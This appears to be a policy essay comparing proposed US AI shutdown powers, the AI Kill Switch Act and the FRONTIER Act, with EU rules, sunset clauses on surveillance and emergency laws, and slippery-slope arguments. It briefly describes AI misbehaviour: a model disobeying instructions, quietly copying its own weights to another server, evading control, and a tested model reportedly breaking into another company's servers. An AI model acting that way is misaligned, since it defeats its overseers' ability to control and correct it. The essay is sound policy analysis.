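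The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These figures could change, because the secretary of homeland security would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year, weighing the burden on small businesses, national security and any other factor he or she considers relevant.

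A covered company would have to be able to stop running its model, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days. If the secretary determined that one had occurred, the secretary could order the company to take any of those steps. A company that broke the general rules would risk a fine of up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for defying an emergency order.

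The company could challenge an order in the D.C. Circuit. But the bill has no time limit on orders, no expiry date for the power and no bar on orders based on opinions in a model's output.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise, a member will have to reintroduce it, and by then Lieu will be in the leadership of a Democratic House.

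Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, contains a rival shutdown power. The table draws on the bill's text and on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
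| Written finding | Not required | Required for a final order |
| Length of an order | No limit | 45 days if provisional; 90 days if final, renewable on a fresh finding |
| Court review | D.C. Circuit | Federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Largest daily fine | $20 million | $10 million per violation |
| Can officials widen coverage? | Yes, by rule | No, they can only raise the thresholds |

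Some critics oppose both powers. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls a mandated kill switch "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Congress dropped a 2010 proposal for emergency powers over computer networks partly because of similar fears. Its sponsors rewrote it the next year to say that no official could shut down the internet, but it still failed.

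### Which harms count?

A law's definition of harm is its strongest safeguard against a minister suspending a chatbot because of its answers. The EU AI Act's definition is very wide. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". This covers biological weapons, but an official could argue that it also covers political polarisation.

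The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 is much more specific. It names four risks that a company must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The first draft of the code had also listed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. A shorter list gives companies and inspectors something definite to test, though "harmful manipulation" still comes close to political speech. But the list does not confine the Commission's powers. Companies that sign the code must also look for other systemic risks, and a company may decline to sign, as Meta did. The wide definition of systemic risk remains law, so a future Commission could rely on it without asking the European Parliament.

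The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the risks it covers in the bill itself. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or violent or property crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An official would struggle to apply this definition to a chatbot because of its views on immigration.

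The Kill Switch Act is looser. It sets a clear test for one kind of covered incident, which is conduct that nobody intended and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. But another kind, a "loss-of-control scenario", requires no harm. The model only has to pursue a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context".

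Suppose a broadcaster instructs its chatbot to stay neutral about an election, but the chatbot keeps urging readers to vote against the government. The secretary could call this a loss of control in a high-stakes context and order the developer to suspend the model. Courts would probably strike down the order under the First Amendment, but perhaps not before the election.

Adding this sentence to the law would help confine the power: "The secretary may not issue an order because of the opinions a model expresses." It would reduce the law's coverage only slightly. If a model talked people into attacking power stations, the secretary could still base an order on the attacks. Requiring a minimum level of harm for loss-of-control incidents would reduce coverage more, because a model that quietly copies its own weights to another server may do no damage until it is too late to stop it.

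### What must officials prove?

The secretary can act under the Kill Switch Act only after a covered incident. This prevents shutdowns based on a prediction, which officials can invent more easily than an incident such as ten deaths. But the secretary would also have to wait for a disaster to happen even if everyone expected it, unless the model had already done something else that the Act lists as a covered incident.

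Lieu's office says the bill addresses both incidents that prompted it, but this is unclear because the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable 5 by testing the model, so the secretary might have had no incident to act on. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach also began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that breaking into another company's servers was no longer part of a controlled test, but the sponsors could have made this clear by adding a sentence to the bill.

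The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce act before anyone is hurt, and it relies on evidence requirements to prevent abuse. The secretary would need only a preliminary determination to issue a provisional order, but a written finding to issue a final one. This suits an emergency well, because officials can stop a model on the facts they have and justify the decision later. The weakness is the 45-day gap between the two orders. The whole Fable 5 episode lasted 18 days, and a developer reportedly could not ask a court to halt a provisional order until the government issued a final one. A limit of one or two weeks would leave less room for an order whose real purpose was delay.

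A law must also specify who bears the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can ask for an expedited hearing at which the secretary must justify the order. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act would have favoured the government. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published this model bill in 2024. If the regulator tightened a definition or a scoring rule, a court could weaken the change only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the regulator had exceeded its authority. Few companies could prove that a looser rule was harmless. The drafters wanted to stop judges from risking a catastrophe, but the clause would also have protected mistaken rules.

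### Who signs the order?

Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Consultation brings in expertise, but the secretary can ignore the advice. Requiring one of the two officials to agree in writing would make it harder to issue an order for personal or political reasons, though a president who wanted the order could pressure both. The requirement would also take time, and an official who could not be reached might delay an urgent order, so the law would need to name deputies.

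Outside experts provide a different kind of check. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed independent verifiers, who must alert the secretary within 72 hours if they conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But the secretary can act without such an alert. If the law required one, inventing grounds for an order would be much harder, but the government might have to wait for a private firm that the developer pays.

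The 2024 model bill would have created a new agency and barred its senior staff from owning AI shares or having worked at a leading developer in the previous three years. This would have guarded against favouritism towards an old employer, but it would also have excluded many of the people who understand the technology. The bill offered less protection against political favouritism, because the agency would have scored permit applications partly on the applicant's reputation. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, praised much of the bill but warned that this could lead to denying Elon Musk a permit or locking out newcomers.

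### The least restrictive order

Even an official with a good reason to act may do more than the danger requires. The Kill Switch Act asks for action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It also tells the secretary, when writing the general rules, to consider a series of graduated steps:

1. slow the model down or limit access to it
2. disable one capability
3. suspend the model
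4. shut it down

Another option is to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. This matters to a hospital or bank that has built its systems on it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden order could threaten customers' business continuity.

Requiring a "proportionate" response limits officials less than requiring the "least restrictive" one. If someone is using a model through one customer's account to attack a water company, a full shutdown might be proportionate to so serious an attack, but suspending the account would end it. Under a least-restrictive rule, the secretary would have to start with the account or explain why that would fail. This makes it harder for officials to use an emergency as a pretext for punishing a company. But they could choose too mild a step while the attack continues,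 so legislators might allow a full shutdown for, say, 72 hours and apply the least-restrictive rule after that.

The bill's power over individual accounts should be narrower too. An emergency order can suspend a user whom the secretary identifies as posing a risk of "a violation of law or the terms of service". After a real incident, an official might try to suspend a journalist who had pasted leaked documents into a chatbot. The company could object that this had nothing to do with the incident. That objection would be stronger if the sponsors deleted the quoted phrase and let the secretary suspend only users who pose a risk of another covered incident.

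### Limits on the use of information

A shutdown power also produces information. After an order under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have to preserve the model's weights and its "telemetry", which the bill does not define and which could include users' conversations. The bill exempts the non-public information companies submit from freedom of information laws, which keeps it from competitors and the press. But it does not restrict what the Department of Homeland Security, which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement, does with that information.

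European law restricts the reuse of personal data through a rule called purpose limitation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who collects personal data must do so for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. To judge whether a new use is compatible, an organisation considers how that use relates to the original purpose, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption.

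For example, an AI regulator that received the names of engineers who witnessed an incident could contact them about a related fault. It could not normally give the names to a minister who wanted to know which of them had criticised the government.

Purpose limitation in the GDPR has large exceptions. The regulation treats archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research and statistics as compatible uses if there are suitable safeguards. A person can consent to a new use. A legislature can also authorise an incompatible use if this is necessary and proportionate for aims such as national security, criminal investigation or tax collection. So purpose limitation can stop an official from repurposing data on their own authority, but it leaves a parliament considerable freedom to change the rules. It also protects people rather than companies, and most of an incident report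 concerns a company.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 uses a list instead of a general principle. Congress wanted companies to tell the government about cyberattacks, and companies feared what officials would do with the details. The Act therefore says that federal agencies may use the information "solely" for listed purposes. They may use it to:

- protect computer systems and identify threats or weaknesses
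- respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
- respond to serious threats to children
- investigate or prosecute crimes arising from those threats to life, safety or the economy, along with certain offences such as identity theft, computer fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets

An official can check a proposed use against this list without having to decide what is "compatible". But a list can grow before a bill passes. Here, the last item made a reporting scheme for cyberattacks a possible source of evidence for several kinds of prosecution. Changing a single word can also widen a permitted use. An earlier Senate version required an "imminent" threat of death or injury, while the final law requires only a "specific" one, which might be years away.

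The Act's most useful clause for AI forbids governments from using the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, except to develop rules on the security of information systems. A similar clause in an AI law would let a developer report a near miss without worrying that the Pentagon would cite it in a contract dispute. But a regulator might learn of a dangerous practice from a report and be unable to act on it. Legislators could allow an exception for enforcing the AI safety law itself, but that would give companies some reason to report less.

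### Notice and reasons

A company needs to know the reasons for an order to argue against it, but the Kill Switch Act does not require the order to give any. The secretary must report each order and the determination behind it to Congress, but the act sets no deadline for the report. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary then has five days to answer, and the request is considered refused if no answer comes. The order stays in force throughout.

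The D.C. Circuit may be slow to help. In Anthropic's case, the court ruled 170 days after refusing to suspend the designation. A company that defied a shutdown order for that long could face fines of up to $3.4 billion, so almost any company would obey first and sue afterwards.

Under the FRONTIER Act, every order must state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed. This would have helped Anthropic in June, when Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls on Fable 5 but set no criteria for doing so. Stated conditions also make it harder for the secretary to demand something unrelated, such as a data centre in a depressed region, because the demand would appear in the order.

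Written reasons take hours to prepare and can expose an unfixed weakness to attackers. A law can largely avoid these problems by requiring a short statement within a day, with sensitive details in a sealed annex for the company and the court. Warning the company in advance is riskier, because it might release its weights before the order arrives. The FRONTIER Act therefore lets the secretary skip notice before a provisional order if the risk is too imminent. But officials could claim this every time, and Hegseth claimed it while letting the Pentagon use Claude for another six months.

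### Penalties for officials

The Kill Switch Act sets fines for companies but no penalty for an official who misuses the power. Under the 2024 model bill, according to Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, agency employees could have faced prosecution for "willfully and intentionally" refusing to perform their duties. An employee unsure about an order would then have had a personal reason to carry it out.

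Australia made almost any improper use of COVIDSafe data a crime. A criminal penalty deters a junior official tempted to look something up for a friend. It is less likely to deter a minister, because prosecutors have to prove intent and may work for the same government. The fear of prosecution can also stop officials from sharing information they should share, and something similar happened in the FBI before the September 11 attacks.

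People can enforce a right to damages without relying on a prosecutor. American tax law lets a taxpayer sue the government for at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure. If all 42,695 disclosures that Judge Kollar-Kotelly identified led to successful claims, the government would owe at least about $42.7 million, although the law excuses a good-faith misreading of the rules. A developer wrongly shut down for a month could lose far more than that. Legislators would probably have to cap the developer's claim, because otherwise officials might hesitate to stop a dangerous model.

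### Rewriting a loose clause

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act contains the broadest emergency powers of any of these bills. Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) presented them as a way for the government to intervene quickly. According to thezvi, the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year without Congress, and the government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier development.

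The regulator could also act before the president did. Reason's article said such action could last up to six months, but Green-Lowe (2024), replying for the drafters in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, said the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. The bill had no sponsor in Congress when Reason's article appeared in 2024.

After listing the specific emergency powers, the drafters added a catch-all. As thezvi reports, it would have let the administrator take "any other actions" that fitted the Act's overall scheme and that the administrator "deems necessary" to guard against a serious and imminent threat to security. Another clause told courts to interpret the whole Act broadly. "Any other actions" could include ordering a company to replace its chief executive, and "deems" makes the administrator's own opinion the test. A narrower version might read:

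> If none of the actions listed above would be enough, the Administrator may order the developer of a named model to take one further action. The Administrator must first find in writing, on stated evidence, that the model is likely to contribute to the death of more than 50 people within 30 days, and that no less restrictive action would prevent this. The order may apply only to that model and ends after seven days. The Administrator may not base the order on opinions expressed by the model or its developer, or on any dispute between the developer and the government.

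This would still let the administrator respond to something the drafters had not imagined. But the administrator could not use it to stop a model from emptying bank accounts or to act against a danger two months away. Anyone who finds these limits unacceptable can add financial damage or lengthen the period, but would have to defend the change in public.

### When the danger is new

The strongest argument for loose wording is that nobody can list the dangers of future AI. On this view, a legislature that waits to understand a new threat may act too late. Thezvi dislikes states of emergency but asks critics of the model bill what they would want a president to do about an imminent threat from an AI system. If the law doesn't cover such a threat, the president will probably act anyway and look for a legal basis afterwards.

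The FRONTIER Act shows that the worry is reasonable. If a model that helps nurses calculate drug doses developed a fault and killed 60 patients in one night, the secretary might have no power under section 8 to suspend it. The number of deaths would be high enough, but the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control.

A law that lists the ways a model can cause harm can miss some of them, and legislators can fix this by listing results instead. "More than 50 deaths" covers both a faulty dosing model and an attack that nobody has thought of yet, but gives an official no authority over a chatbot's opinions. Results are harder to use as a test before anyone has died, because an official can always predict deaths. The written finding, the short time limit and the burden of proof therefore matter more under this kind of definition.

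A narrow statute also achieves little if officials can keep using a broad one. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick based the Fable 5 order on emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, so a successor could cite the same grounds and argue that section 8 did not apply. To prevent this, Congress would have to specify which uses of export control law the new power replaces, without weakening controls on sales to foreign armies.

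### When officials skip a step

Even precise safeguards fail if courts excuse officials who ignore them. The D.C. Circuit did this in the Anthropic case when it called the Pentagon's procedural failure harmless. The Kill Switch Act would send legal challenges to the same court.

Legislators can reduce this risk by stating in the law what happens when an official skips a required step. For example, a statute could say that an order lapses after 24 hours unless the company has received written reasons. The company would then need to persuade a judge only that the reasons never arrived, not that they would have changed the secretary's mind. Because a clerical mistake could then lift the restrictions on a dangerous model, the law should let the secretary issue a corrected order at once, but not reissue the defective one.

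## Do sunset clauses and outside review work?

A tightly worded power can still outlast the reason for it. A sunset clause deals with this by ending the power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the US Senate, for example, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to proceed, so 41 senators who support a permanent power can usually block its repeal. An expiry date лets 41 opponents usually block renewal instead, or demand changes in return for their votes.

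Opponents lose much of this leverage when the renewal is part of a bill they are unwilling to reject. They also need to know how officials have used the power, or they will have little to object to.

### The Patriot Act's expiring sections

Congress gave 16 sections of the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. Section 213, which allowed secret searches and came to be used mainly for drug enforcement, had no expiry date, so Congress never had to vote on renewing it. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*. One of the 14 was section 218, with its "significant purpose" test.

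The two that stayed temporary were section 206, which allowed wiretaps that follow a target from phone to phone, and section 215, which let the FBI demand business records and other "tangible things". A 2004 law had added a third temporary power, covering "lone wolf" terrorists with no known link to a foreign group. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight laws that extended one or more of these powers, including a defence spending act that did so for only two months.

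The renewal votes did little while the public was unaware of how the powers were being used. When Congress renewed section 215 in 2011, few people knew that the National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, the next deadline, in June 2015, had much more effect. The three powers lapsed for a day before Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which extended them but ended the bulk collection. R Street credits the expiry date with opening the debate. Without it, congressional leaders could have refused to schedule a vote.

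But information doesn't always lead legislators to let a power expire. The Justice Department acknowledged in 2009 that it had never used the lone-wolf power, as Liu notes, but Congress kept renewing it for another decade.

All three powers lapsed on 15 March 2020. GBH's *With old GOP consensus changed, Senate set to resume debate on FISA* (2020) attributes this to inaction, partly because members were busy with coronavirus relief. The Senate passed a renewal that May, but Trump threatened a veto and the House dropped it. The sunset clause ended the powers without Congress ever deciding to end them. Officials can still use them in investigations that began before the deadline, or for offences committed before it.

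### Section 702 misses a deadline

Section 702, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual court orders, has had an expiry date since Congress created it.

| Date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| July 2008 | Created the power, to expire at the end of 2012 |
| December 2012 | Renewed it for five years |
| January 2018 | Renewed it to the end of 2023, with some limits on FBI searches |
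| December 2023 | Extended it to April 2024 in the annual defence bill |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years, with extensive changes |
| April 2026 | Passed two short extensions, the second to 12 June |
| June 2026 | Let it lapse |

The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that Congress has generally amended section 702 in the bills that renew it. These amendments have both limited and expanded the power. In 2024 Congress restricted FBI searches and banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, but it also widened the range of businesses that must help with surveillance to include many with access to communications equipment. Supporters point to more than 50 reforms in that law, while Goitein (2026), a critic at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that it had vastly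 expanded the power's potential reach. A sunset clause can therefore contribute to mission creep, because agencies can ask Congress to add new powers to each renewal bill.

A sunset clause can also produce a real vote. In 2024 an amendment requiring a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212.

This year's attempts to renew section 702 failed. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to extend it for three years, but attached the extension to an unrelated Senate bill and added a ban on a central bank digital currency, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The Senate declined to take it up. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting head of the intelligence agencies. Democrats refused to support any extension until he withdrew the choice, and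 a stopgap failed in the House by 198 to 218, as LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* reports. Republicans objected that the appointment had nothing to do with the law, but distrust of the person who would hold a power is a sensible reason not to renew it.

Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed. The surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of it in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, has testified that the lapse did not substantially reduce the number of communications collected. This continuity prevented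 a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also gave Congress little reason to act quickly.

Some supporters of section 702 now want to put its renewal in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who wants Congress to act before the new Democratic majorities take over because they would pass "a very different 702". Intelligence officials argue that delay endangers lives, and Clayton fears that communications companies will stop complying. But Himes's reason suggests that bundling would also let supporters avoid a vote on changes that they might lose. More than two dozen advocacy groups have asked Congress to keep section 702 out of any must-pass bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.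 In early December, negotiators had still not finished the defence bill.

The published record members would rely on may also be incomplete. The surveillance court's March ruling reportedly criticised filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without logging a search. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an advocacy article, argues that the annual totals could omit such searches. If the article is right, the 94% fall in FBI searches since 2022 overstates the improvement, and outsiders can't tell by how much. The ruling is still secret, although the government's 180-day target for reviewing it for release passed in September, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*.

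### Britain's temporary laws

In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. The Act was due to expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it.

Parliament renewed or replaced the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 for 26 years. Renewal soon became annual, after a short debate on an order that MPs could approve or reject but not amend. Labour voted against renewal for much of its time in opposition, but the Conservative majority always prevailed. The annual vote did make it easy to drop individual powers, and in 1998 a Labour government let the power to ban people from all or part of the UK lapse. Parliament then replaced the temporary law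 with a permanent one, the Terrorism Act 2000, which contained the section 44 stop-and-search power.

Irish republican bombings continued for most of that period, so the renewals may have been justified, but they had little chance of changing the law.

Most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 expired after two years, and ministers ended some of them early. The House of Commons also had to vote every six months on whether to keep these powers, but this was a weak check because MPs had to accept or reject them all together. An MP who wanted to end the power to detain infectious people would also have had to vote against provisions on sick pay. In March 2021 the Commons voted 484 to 76 to keep the powers.

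The two-year limit on the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 probably worked because the emergency faded and ministers had little use for most of the powers. Parliament kept some changes, such as wider use of video links in court, by passing them in an ordinary law. The Act's expiry also didn't affect England's main lockdown power, because most of the restrictions were made under a 1984 public health law that has no end date.

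### Emergencies that presidents renew

In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States had been in a declared emergency for forty years. Four declarations were still in force, the oldest from the 1933 banking crisis, and they gave the president access to about 470 special legal provisions. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that rested on those declarations and set rules for new declarations.

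Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. This resembles a sunset clause, except that the person who holds the power also decides whether to renew it. Presidents have routinely renewed emergencies, and roughly fifty are now in force. The Act also requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty.

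Under the original National Emergencies Act, the two chambers of Congress could end an emergency by passing a resolution that the president didn't have to sign. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about deportation, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot use such "legislative vetoes" to overrule the executive. Two years later Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

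The change reversed who had to act. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Congress did end the Covid-19 national emergency in April 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bipartisan bill, would restore the original balance by ending most emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them.

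### Should renewal get harder each time?

Scholars disagree about whether sunset clauses are worthwhile. The law professor Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that they suit new risks, because legislators can act on limited information and decide again when they know more. Antonios Kouroutakis defends them in a 2017 book as a way to preserve the separation of powers. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, similarly argues that they restore some balance between Congress and the executive.

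John Finn, who studied anti-terrorism laws, doubted in 2010 that sunset clauses produce the careful debate their supporters promise. Emily Berman went further in 2013 and argued that they help entrench excessive security measures. This could happen if legislators accept a harsh law because it is temporary, then renew it with little thought. The 1974 British Act fits that account quite well, but the USA Freedom Act doesn't.

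John Ip took a more favourable view, also in 2013, while accepting that sunset clauses guarantee nothing. One worked in Canada in 2007, when the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending two anti-terrorism powers, one to arrest people preventively and one to compel testimony. Police had hardly used either, MPs could vote on them separately, and the government lacked a majority. Parliament brought both powers back in 2013, six years after they lapsed.

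Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed making emergency powers progressively harder to renew. Under his plan for emergencies after a terrorist attack, the president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority in Congress could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires 60% for every extension after the first.

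Requiring a larger majority for each renewal would stop an emergency from continuing on party-line votes. April's House vote on section 702 reached only 55%, so it would have failed at the second stage. But the British vote on the coronavirus powers reached 86%, enough to pass at every stage, even though MPs could not reject individual powers.

Ackerman designed his plan for an attack whose shock fades. The danger from AI might be greater at the fourth renewal than at the first, but by then just over a fifth of legislators could end the power. The plan would suit a declared AI emergency, or a long suspension of one model, better than a regulator's permanent authority to act.

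### Reviewers who can read the secrets

Legislators rarely have the time or security clearance to examine how officials use a secret power. Britain appoints an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation to do it for them. The reviewer is usually a senior lawyer who works part-time, reads classified material, and writes reports that ministers must lay before Parliament. The position grew out of reviews of the 1974 Act and its successors.

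The reviewer can't overrule anyone. In 2009 Lord Carlile, then the reviewer, wrote that he could see no justification for applying section 44 permanently to all of Greater London, but police kept searching people without suspicion. The European Court of Human Rights drew on his reports when it ruled against the power the next year. His successor, David Anderson, had more direct influence. In 2015 he recommended that judges approve interception warrants, and Parliament made this a requirement the following year. Both men depended on the government's cooperation, since the home secretary appoints the reviewer and decides whether to offer another term.

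The closest American equivalent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has five members, at most three of them from one party. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk phone-records programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, so Congress had that finding before the 2015 deadline. In 2023 a majority of the board recommended requiring court approval for searches of section 702 data about Americans, but the House narrowly rejected that requirement the next year.

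The president nominates the board's members, and both parties have neglected it. It had no members from 2008 to 2012, under Bush and then Obama. In January 2025, fifteen months before Section 702 was due to expire, Trump removed its three Democratic members. That left one member, two short of a quorum, so the board could not open new inquiries or adopt reports in the normal way. Two of the dismissed members sued, and a federal judge ruled in May that their removal was unlawful. An appeals court put his ruling on hold, which kept both men off the board while the case continued.

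The removals show that a balanced membership does little to protect a board whose members the president can dismiss. An AI reviewer would be safer inside the legislative branch. The head of GAO, Congress's audit agency, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early. GAO would need access to classified tests, including the government's hacking benchmark, and the law should grant that access explicitly because agencies sometimes resist GAO's requests.

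### An expiry date for an AI safety power

A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 contains two sunset clauses. Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the powers of CAISI, the federal testing body, would end three years after enactment, as would a ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Developers would want to keep the ban and many safety groups would want to keep CAISI, so the shared deadline would give both a reason to negotiate.

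Three years is a reasonable interval between renewal votes on a power to suspend models. It covers several generations of frontier models and leaves time to collect evidence, whereas yearly votes might become as routine as Britain's did. Incident reporting requirements are less coercive, so they could run longer between votes.

The expiry date matters too. NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) describes members of both parties who switched sides on section 702 after the presidency changed hands. If an AI power expired a few months after the next presidential election, the legislators who passed it would not know who would hold it when renewal came up. The deadline should also avoid the end of September, when government funding usually runs out and Congress attaches whatever other measures it can to the funding bill.

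Six months before the vote, GAO could publish:

- every order, with its legal ground, its length and whether a court or official reversed it
- every informal request to delay or restrict a model
- each agency that received incident reports or test results, and what it did with them
- any dangerous model that officials could not act against

The report should include informal requests because a developer may comply with one to avoid an order, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.6. Auditors should check the agencies' logs directly, given the doubts about the section 702 counts.

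The main danger of a sunset clause is that a power may lapse while it is still needed. In the autumn of 2025, both the Defense Production Act and the 2015 law on sharing cyberattack information expired for several weeks, largely because Congress was deadlocked over government funding. If an AI shutdown power expired in the same way during a 90-day suspension of a model that had helped attackers break into hospitals, the developer could lawfully restore the model the next morning.

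Legislators can prevent this by letting existing orders run to the end of their terms, as they did for section 702. Letting orders run for ninety days after a lapse would be safer than a year, which takes most of the pressure to act off Congress. Legislators can also decide which rules apply after a lapse. When the last section 702 orders expire, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. An AI law could similarly require the secretary to get a judge's approval before suspending a model. That would be slower in an emergency, but officials could still stop a dangerous model while Congress debated.

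## When is a slippery-slope argument against an AI safety power sound?

Some opponents of a shutdown power would reject it even if it had a narrow definition of harm, an expiry date and an outside reviewer. They may agree that officials should be able to stop a model that is helping criminals attack hospitals, but they expect officials to use the same power later on models that merely annoy the government. This is a slippery-slope argument, an objection that a first step makes a later, worse step more likely. Most people would accept such an argument as a reason not to try heroin, although logic textbooks often list slippery-slope arguments among the fallacies.

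### What the critic has to show

In a 1985 analysis of slippery-slope arguments, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer called the step under discussion the "instant case" and the feared later step the "danger case". Mayo explains in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* that, on Schauer's account, someone making such an argument concedes that the instant case is acceptable in itself but claims that it makes an unacceptable danger case more likely.

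People often confuse a slippery-slope argument with a complaint that a law is too broad. If a bill's wording already lets a minister suspend a chatbot for its opinions, the critic doesn't need to predict anything. The objection that the AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control too loosely is a complaint about breadth, and the sponsors could answer it by redrafting. Another critic might accept the suspension but object to a cabinet secretary ordering it. Schauer treated this as a separate objection about authority. Mayo thinks it is usually a slippery-slope argument, because people mind giving someone authority mainly when they fear what that person will decide later.

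Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, describes the path between the two cases. Someone takes a small step that leads to others, and "drivers" such as habit or precedent make it increasingly hard to stop. She loses control somewhere in a grey zone, but she can't tell in advance where. Walton's example is a father warning his daughter about heroin. She could stop after the first dose, and perhaps after the fifth, but at some point she will be addicted, and nobody can say when.

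Walton thinks the father's argument is reasonable, though new facts could defeat it. He is less impressed by the claim that Britain took the first step towards "designer babies" in 2015, when it allowed the creation of babies with genetic material from three people. Critics named the first and last steps but none of the steps in between. Supporters replied that approving one procedure does not automatically mean approving others, and Walton thinks this reply was enough to answer the critics.

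A good slippery-slope argument can still properly shift the burden of proof, according to Walton, whom Van der Burg (1993) quotes in the book review *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*. If a critic describes a believable path from the hospital attack to the chatbot, supporters of the power should explain what would block it, even though the critic has not proved that anyone will follow that path.

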